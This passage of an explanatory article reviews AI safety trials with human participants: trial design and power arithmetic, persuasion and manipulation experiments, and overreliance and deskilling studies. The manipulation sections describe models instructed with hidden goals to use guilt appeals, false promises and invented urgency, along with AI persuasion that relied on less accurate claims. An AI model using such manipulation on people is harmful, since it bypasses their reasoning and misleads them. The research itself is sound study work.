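# AI safety questions about how people respond, and whether simulated people can answer them

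## Safety questions whose answer lies in how people respond

Researchers can test whether a language model knows a laboratory method by questioning the model alone and comparing its score with an expert's. To find out whether a beginner with access to that model succeeds in a laboratory, they have to recruit beginners, give some of them the model, and observe the results. A high score doesn't guarantee that beginners will succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that do well on biology benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and a trial of 153 novices in which those models brought no significant gain in completed laboratory work.

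AI safety is the study of the harm AI systems may do and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns the systems themselves: what they can do, whether they follow instructions, and whether they refuse dangerous requests. Part of it concerns how a system affects people. A safety question is about human response when its answer is a change in what real people believe, decide, do or feel.

These questions fall into four groups. The first, persuasion and manipulation, covers whether talking with an AI system changes what people believe or choose, and whether the system does this by deceiving or pressuring them. The second, overreliance, covers how often and under what conditions people accept a system's output when it is wrong. The third, uplift for misuse, covers whether AI helps someone who wants to do damage, with a pathogen or by breaking into computers, get further than they would with other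 resources available to them. The fourth, psychological harm, covers whether using a system harms people's mental wellbeing, for example by making them emotionally dependent on it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organisations define "uplift" differently. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ties the term to harmful uses, while the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance. The paper also objects that the word presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

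A study belongs to these families only if it studies how people respond. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI safety research often uses people as tools. For example, raters give preferences that are used to train a model, and testers try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming. In both cases, the object of study is the model.

AI systems now do a growing share of research work, so it is more important to know which safety questions still need human participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February 2026 description of GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI was describing its own product, and "instrumental" is a vague word. Still, if software can write test questions, run them and analyse the results, safety testing that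 needs no participants gets faster, and the studies that do need them take up a larger share of the total time.

New models also come out in quick succession. By the same account, four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025. Anyone with access to a new model can run an existing benchmark on it the same afternoon. But if a reviewer of a human trial asks for results on another model, the researchers need a new group of participants, as a practitioner explains in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

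Researchers in the field are aware of the shortage. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17. In every discipline compared, respondents valued human studies more than they practised them. One governance researcher said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". The interviewees had volunteered, and probably lean towards human research more than their colleagues do. But technical researchers in the survey also said they used human methods less than they would like, even though they rated those methods less highly than social scientists did.

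An obvious alternative is to simulate the participants. A simulated participant is a language model that researchers have prompted or trained to answer as a person in the study would. They might give it an age, a gender and a level of education, show it what a real participant would see, and ask how that person would respond. The answer arrives almost immediately and costs very little.

One objection is that simulating the people being studied can't answer the question, because the results describe a model rather than people. Bo and colleagues make a version of this objection, arguing that simulated reactions are faster and cheaper to collect but measure the wrong thing. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make a statistical version in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, arguing that a simulation's agreement with past human results doesn't guarantee that it will be free of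 systematic error in a new study.

The main reply is that simulations may still reduce the amount of human testing needed, even if they can't fully replace people. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a pilot simulation, researchers try many candidate designs on simulated participants and test only the most promising ones on people. In statistical calibration, they collect a smaller human sample alongside a large simulated one and use the human answers to correct the simulated ones. How much human testing either method could save depends on how many people a trial would otherwise need, which depends on what the trial is meant to estimate.

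### What a trial estimates

If a chatbot argues for a policy and people rate their support for that policy from 0 to 100, each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the support they would report after talking with the chatbot, and Y(0) is the support they would report without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the same person can't both have the conversation and not have it. Researchers therefore try to estimate the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over a population.

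The table gives four invented people, with both outcomes filled in as no real study could fill them in.

| Person | Y(1), with chatbot | Y(0), without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Chloe | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| Dev | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Average | 50 | 47.5 | +2.5 |

Suppose people choose for themselves whether to try the chatbot, and the two who do are Ana and Chloe, who like the policy best to start with. Their average afterwards is 67.5, against 35 for Ben and Dev. The chatbot appears to add 32.5 points, but the two pairs already differed by 25 points before anyone used it.

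Randomisation removes this bias by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot, but any single trial can still be far off. With two people in each group, there are six possible draws, and their estimates range from −27.5 to +32.5. The average of the six estimates is exactly 2.5, the true average treatment effect. The draw is independent of people's potential outcomes, so the group with the chatbot gives an unbiased estimate of E[Y(1)], the group without it gives one of E[Y(0)], and the difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. Narrowing the spread of the estimates requires a larger sample.

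Dev moves in the opposite direction from Ana and Chloe, which the average hides. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect near zero can conceal large effects, good or bad, in some subgroups. This limitation is especially serious for psychological harm, which may affect only a few users.

The control group is the people who go without the condition under study. Measuring the same people beforehand can't replace a control group, because people also change for reasons unrelated to the AI system, such as practice. The question a trial answers depends partly on what the control group gets instead. In uplift trials, the control group often has basic internet access but no AI assistance, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. This is getting harder to maintain, because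 search engines now have AI built in and participants in the control group can open a commercial chatbot at home. If the chatbot helps them, the two groups become more alike and the trial understates the effect.

Potential outcomes also rest on two assumptions that are hard to meet in studies of AI. The first is that one person's result doesn't depend on which group another person is in, but classmates and colleagues share tips. The second is that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial, but a model can change without changing its name. A cybersecurity practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, which the researchers could not undo. A trial that spans such an update estimates the effect of a product that changed partway through.

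Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, the primary outcome (the one result that counts as the main test), the sample size and the planned analysis in a public registry before data collection starts. It guards against the common temptation to report whichever results turn out to be significant. A team that measures 12 outcomes in 4 subgroups runs 48 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold it should expect two or three "significant" results even if the system has no effect. With a registered plan, readers can tell whether the published result is the one the team set out to test.

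A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. A 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial many times. Over those repetitions, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, the result is not significant at the 5% level, but this does not show that there is no effect. A trial with 55 people in each group that finds no difference still has an interval reaching about 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's outcomes spread) either side of zero. A developer's report of "no significant uplift" in a safety evaluation therefore does not, by itself, rule out a real uplift.

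### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly plan for 80%. For two groups, or arms, of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n per arm = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

δ is the difference to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The two z values come from the normal curve, with z_α/2 setting how strict the test is (1.96 for a 5% threshold) and z_β setting its power (0.84 for 80%).

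The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between two group averages, which is σ√(2/n). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen four times in five, the true difference, δ, must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.80²/d², where d = δ/σ is the effect in standard deviations. Since 2 × 2.80² is about 16, this simplifies to n ≈ 16/d².

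If an AI system shifts opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.1), detecting the shift takes about 16/d² = 1,600 people per arm, or 3,200 in total. Because the formula squares d, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people.

When the outcome is success or failure at a task, the variance σ² depends on the success rate p and equals p(1 − p). To compare success rates of 5% and 10%, the rule uses the average of 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.10 × 0.90, which is 0.069. The difference δ is 0.05, so δ² is 0.0025 and the trial needs about 430 people per arm. Rates this low are realistic for hard laboratory work, as the trial by Hong and colleagues showed. Detecting a much larger effect, such as a jump from 5% to 40%, takes fewer than 20 people per arm by the same formula.

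These are minimum figures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims about AI. That would raise the 16 in the rule to about 27, and the opinion trial would need about 2,700 people per arm. The paper also estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes roughly four times the sample needed to test for the main effect.

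Actual studies are mostly far smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A study that splits 110 people into two equal arms has 80% power only if the effect is at least a little over half a standard deviation. Some biology studies are smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists studies with 8, 10, 57, 100 and 153 participants.

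Small trials can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. With 30 people per arm and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the chance of a significant result is about one in three at the 5% threshold. An estimate has to exceed roughly 0.5 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect. Anyone who reads only those trials will overestimate the AI system's effect.

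Not everyone agrees that uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run with volunteers, after which the researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for such studies. They prefer a rich description of how AI changes the way people work, and they argue that regulators do not currently face a single go or no-go decision. Such a description can explain results that a success rate alone does not. But some developers have committed to risk thresholds that rest on evaluations, as Paskov and colleagues note. If a threshold concerns how much an AI system raises a novice's chance of success, somebody has to estimate that increase, with an interval narrow enough to show which side of the threshold it falls on.

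## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion trials can be far larger than laboratory trials, because a participant needs only a web browser and about 15 minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) carried out the work with several universities, and *Science* published it.

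### How an experiment runs

Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements expressing one political opinion. Software then randomly assigned them either to a conversation with a model that argued for a set position or to a control group with no persuasive conversation. It also randomly chose the strategy the model had to follow, such as telling stories or citing evidence. People could leave the conversation after two turns and had to stop after ten. On average, they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. Participants then rated the same statements again. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the 100-point scale. A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked its participants to rate the statements once more.

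Rating people's views beforehand makes the estimate more precise. Final ratings differ largely because people disagreed from the start, and adjusting for the first rating can remove that variation. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of ρ, the rule n ≈ 16/d² becomes n ≈ 16(1 − ρ²)/d². With ρ = 0.8, a trial that needed 1,600 people per arm needs 576.

### What made models more persuasive

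The *Science* study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, including scale (the amount of computing used to train it) and post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product).

| Lever | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
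| Post-training for persuasion | Open-source models with and without a reward model | 2.32 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | Model with and without information about the participant | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Personalisation, which many commentators had feared most, added no more than one point by any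 method.

Instructing models to use facts raised the average persuasive effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, a 27% increase. It also led them to make more fact-checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

The extra claims were less reliable. An automated checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% for the average condition.

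The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

The instruction to use facts has not always made models more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused it word for word in an experiment on two American policy issues and found no overall gain. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people taking its side by 17.1 percentage points without the instruction and 12.7 with it. In the same experiment, models were more persuasive than a campaign video on immigration (20.3 points against 13.5), although the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation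 ran to seven turns.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Outperforming a short video is weak evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people who can answer back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. Software matched each participant live with a human or an AI system without telling them which. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, so the measured effects exclude any change from chatting alone.

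The human persuaders were skilled and had incentives to do well. The strongest amateurs were chosen through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 4 were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

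| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 4.1-point gap is between the coached debaters and the AI in their own experiment. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points.

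For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool. They could use it to argue with the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is consistent with either no benefit or a modest one.

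Slowing the AI down had a much clearer effect. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one condition the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. Models follow word limits loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day with the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the sample already collected. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 57 halfway through, the next target is (51 − 28.5)/0.5 = 45 words. Under these limits the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared: the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

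The researchers assigned the limits at random, so the experiment shows that the AI's speed and length caused its advantage. There is good evidence that speed and length helped by letting the AI give more information, but this is an inference, because the limits changed waiting time, message length and the number of claims together. Under the limits, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well the partner understood them. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of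 a strong case.

### Stated attitudes and real donations

All these results rest on stated outcomes, meaning what people said they thought. Participants give up nothing by reporting a new opinion, and those who guess what the researchers hope to find can give the answer they want. A behavioural outcome records what people do, preferably when doing it requires them to give something up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as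 effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

The donation result is especially important because changing people's attitudes may not change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, but the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective of eight for increasing signing, though it still added 16.2 points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause,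 and raised signing mainly among people who already did.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other. With 8 conditions, the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The ranking of strategies is more informative, and it gives researchers reason to measure behaviour directly. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small act, and neither study tested a vote or a large donation.

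### Measuring manipulation

Persuasion covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. They also distinguish process harm, which is the wrong a manipulative attempt does to its target even if it fails, from outcome harm, which occurs if a successful attempt leaves the person worse off.

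The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. To measure the process of manipulation, a second language model searched the public-policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. To measure outcomes, the researchers recorded changes in participants' beliefs, then offered them choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as giving part of a bonus to a charity, though the charities were fictitious. Researchers are not allowed to cause participants serious harm, so trials of this kind can only use mild stand-ins for such harm.

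The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. In the public-policy experiments, more participants changed their minds in both AI conditions than with the cards, but the additional manipulation did not significantly change beliefs or behaviour any further. It did affect some beliefs about investment and health. The comparison between the two AI conditions is the relevant one for manipulation, because the comparison with the cards also counts participants whom the model persuaded with sound arguments.

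Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt changed fewer minds, while those in which it maligned other people changed more. These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Randomly assigning individual cues would show whether they cause the difference.

Participants can't be relied on to notice when someone is misleading them. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A survey that asks users whether an AI system has deceived them would therefore miss much of the deception.

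Results also varied by place and subject. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and US on 22 of 24 comparisons, and the model had the most influence over investment choices and the least over health. A developer may need a new trial to learn how a model affects people in a new country or field.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The study of expert persuaders had the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second £1 donation, about four and a half months after the first. Hackenburg and colleagues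 did not preregister this follow-up.

They argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months, and that seems right. But the remaining effect is small, which makes lasting influence expensive to study. If ratings are equally variable, a trial designed to detect an effect of 1.9 points needs about 46 times as many people as one designed to detect 12.9 points.

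Chatbots' effects on outcomes other than policy opinions have faded at different rates. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot that explained Republican views, but most of the gain had gone within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no measurable decline in the gain in intellectual humility over 14 days among 400 people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and the result was barely significant at the 5% level. Two weeks is too short to show that a change will last, given how much of the policy effect disappeared between one month and ten months.

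### Paid attention and absent opponents

Researchers paid these participants, and outside a study few people may choose to spend ten minutes on dense political argument with a chatbot. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they typically stayed for seven. This shows that people already taking a survey will keep talking to a chatbot, but not that they would start the conversation themselves. All of the participants also knew they were in a study, unlike the online forum members in some researchers' covert tests of AI persuasion.

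The participants heard only one side, whereas in an election a rival would answer. The nearest test is *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which set Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates and asked raters to judge both sides. The model won 51.2% of them. Llama 3.1 is older than the models that beat the champions, so the result doesn't show how much of the newer models' advantage an opponent would remove. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes another possible design, in which a second AI agent objects to the persuader's arguments in front of the participant.

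Most of these trials also measured the effect of a single conversation on each issue. Repeated conversations might build up a lasting change, or people might tire of them. Repetition can also have side effects. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who used a chatbot to judge news items over four weeks. The chatbot kept correcting their mistakes, but when they judged new items without its help immediately afterwards, their accuracy got steadily worse.

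### What the researchers needed people for

Software can count the claims in a transcript without any participants. But researchers needed people's ratings to show that the number of claims is correlated with changes of opinion, and a trial with a speed limit to show that the AI's advantage depended on how fast it could supply them. The count is also a poor guide to other outcomes. Using it to choose a strategy for the petitions would have meant picking the least effective of the eight. Counting manipulative cues would have been similarly misleading in the public-policy experiments, where more than three times as many replies contained them but no more people changed their minds.

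A simulated participant would have answered each of these questions, but only a comparison with belief change in real people could have shown whether the answers were right. The model's behavior can also change when the person is simulated. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in real ones.

Reusing human data had mixed results in the *Science* study. Its reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations to predict which replies tend to persuade. When open-source models drafted the replies, the ones the reward model selected were more persuasive to new participants. With commercial models, using it did not increase persuasion in the second experiment and increased it by 0.80 points in the third. The researchers needed more than 47,000 further participants across those two experiments to measure these effects.

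## Experiments on overreliance and automation bias

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the models which side to argue. An AI system can also mislead people without anyone intending it, if they trust it when it is wrong. One cause of this overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgment or other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Many safeguards depend on a person checking an AI system's output, and they fail if that person lets errors through.

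### Measuring reliance

Most experiments follow the judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI system's recommendation, and then answers again. The researchers know the correct answers, and they often plant errors in the recommendations because a good model may make too few mistakes to study. Psychologists had used the same design to study how people take advice from one another. Studies applying it to AI became common around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

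They can then calculate three quantities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

overreliance rate = P(follow advice | advice wrong)

underreliance rate = P(reject advice | advice right)

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first numerical estimate toward the AI's suggestion. If someone first estimates 200, the AI suggests 300 and the person settles on 260, the weight is 60/100 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight doesn't measure whether the shift was wise, since moving to 260 is an improvement if the true answer is 300 and a mistake if it is 200.

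Weight of advice is undefined when a person's first answer already matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out a similar problem with yes-or-no questions, where researchers can't infer reliance if the person and the AI agreed from the start. Some researchers therefore measure how often people follow wrong advice only in cases where they began with the right answer. This narrower rate isolates the AI's influence, while the rate across all cases of wrong advice shows how many of the AI's errors people fail to catch.

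Suppose people see AI recommendations in 100 cases, and whenever they overrule an error they find the right answer.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 76 | 12 |
| Person overrules | 4 | 8 |

The final answer is correct in 76 + 8 = 84 of 100 cases, so joint accuracy is 84%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. The underreliance rate is only 4/80 = 5%, but 12 of the AI's 20 errors go uncorrected, an overreliance rate of 60%.

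Average accuracy can hide this problem even when a change makes it worse. Suppose a new display leads people to accept all 80 correct recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Joint accuracy rises to 85%, while the share of errors that pass rises from 60% to 75%. With a for the AI's accuracy, u for the underreliance rate and o for the overreliance rate,

joint accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

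When the model is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), one point of underreliance (u) lowers accuracy as much as four points of overreliance (o). At a = 0.95, it lowers accuracy as much as 19 points of overreliance. Researchers can measure a by testing the model alone, but measuring u and o requires human participants.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern among 240 people who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. The participants saw the AI's advice from the start, and it was right in 75% of cases. The group with the plainest display saw only a recommendation. The group with the richest display also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was higher with the richest display than with the plainest (66.9% versus 61.8%), but people corrected a smaller share of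 the AI's errors (35.4% versus 43.8%).

The overall difference in corrections across the displays could be due to chance, but showing the separate assessments significantly reduced corrections, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups, while accepting all of its errors. A developer who judged the displays by accuracy alone would therefore conclude that people should stop checking the AI.

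A safety check needs appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Trusting AI less in every case would not achieve this. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI's help, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right.

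### Doctors given flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

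Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

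The trial is good evidence that the errors caused the drop, because doctors were randomly assigned to see them or not. But it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also can't show whether the training helped, since everyone received it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured reliance more directly, using a system's own errors. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the system's answer with the medical texts it cited, rated whether those texts supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of that gain may have come from thinking again. Physicians adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and resisted wrong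 advice 64.6% of the time when their first answer was right.

Whether physicians resisted the system's wrong answers depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a physician already convinced by the answer may have read the citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

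Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

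### Loss of skill

If people learn less when AI does the work, they may later be less able to catch its errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

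The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. AI did not save a significant amount of time. The largest gap was in debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Anthropic argues that people will need such skills to oversee AI in high-stakes work.

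Quiz scores seem to depend heavily on how people use the assistant. The seven programmers who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the more capable or more interested ones may have asked the conceptual questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure skill months later.

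In the pilots for this trial, it was hard to keep the control group from using AI. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of participants in the control group used AI, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Their last pilot, with 20 people, found an effect of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the effect in the main trial. They had expected a small pilot to exaggerate the effect, so they planned the main trial for an effect half as large.

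Records of people's work can't easily replace such trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data show how people apply the skills they have, but not whether they are learning new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 for signs that AI was replacing practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower skill growth among most of the programmers, but not among those linked to teams in elite contests. This correlation doesn't establish that AI slowed their growth, because people who were already losing interest may have turned to AI.

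The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 Polish observational study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics introduced software that points out possible growths. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not randomize exposure to AI, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall.

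Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no drop in polyp detection after endoscopists in Norway stopped using AI detection software. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the period of use. Inexperienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after did not differ significantly. Experienced endoscopists' rates barely changed.

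The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and three of its seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It also counted different types of growth from the Polish study. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73 (the odds of finding a growth afterwards divided by the odds before). For experienced endoscopists in Norway, the interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which narrowly excludes a fall that large. Together, the studies leave it unclear whether AI detection erodes endoscopists' skill.

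### Believed and measured benefit

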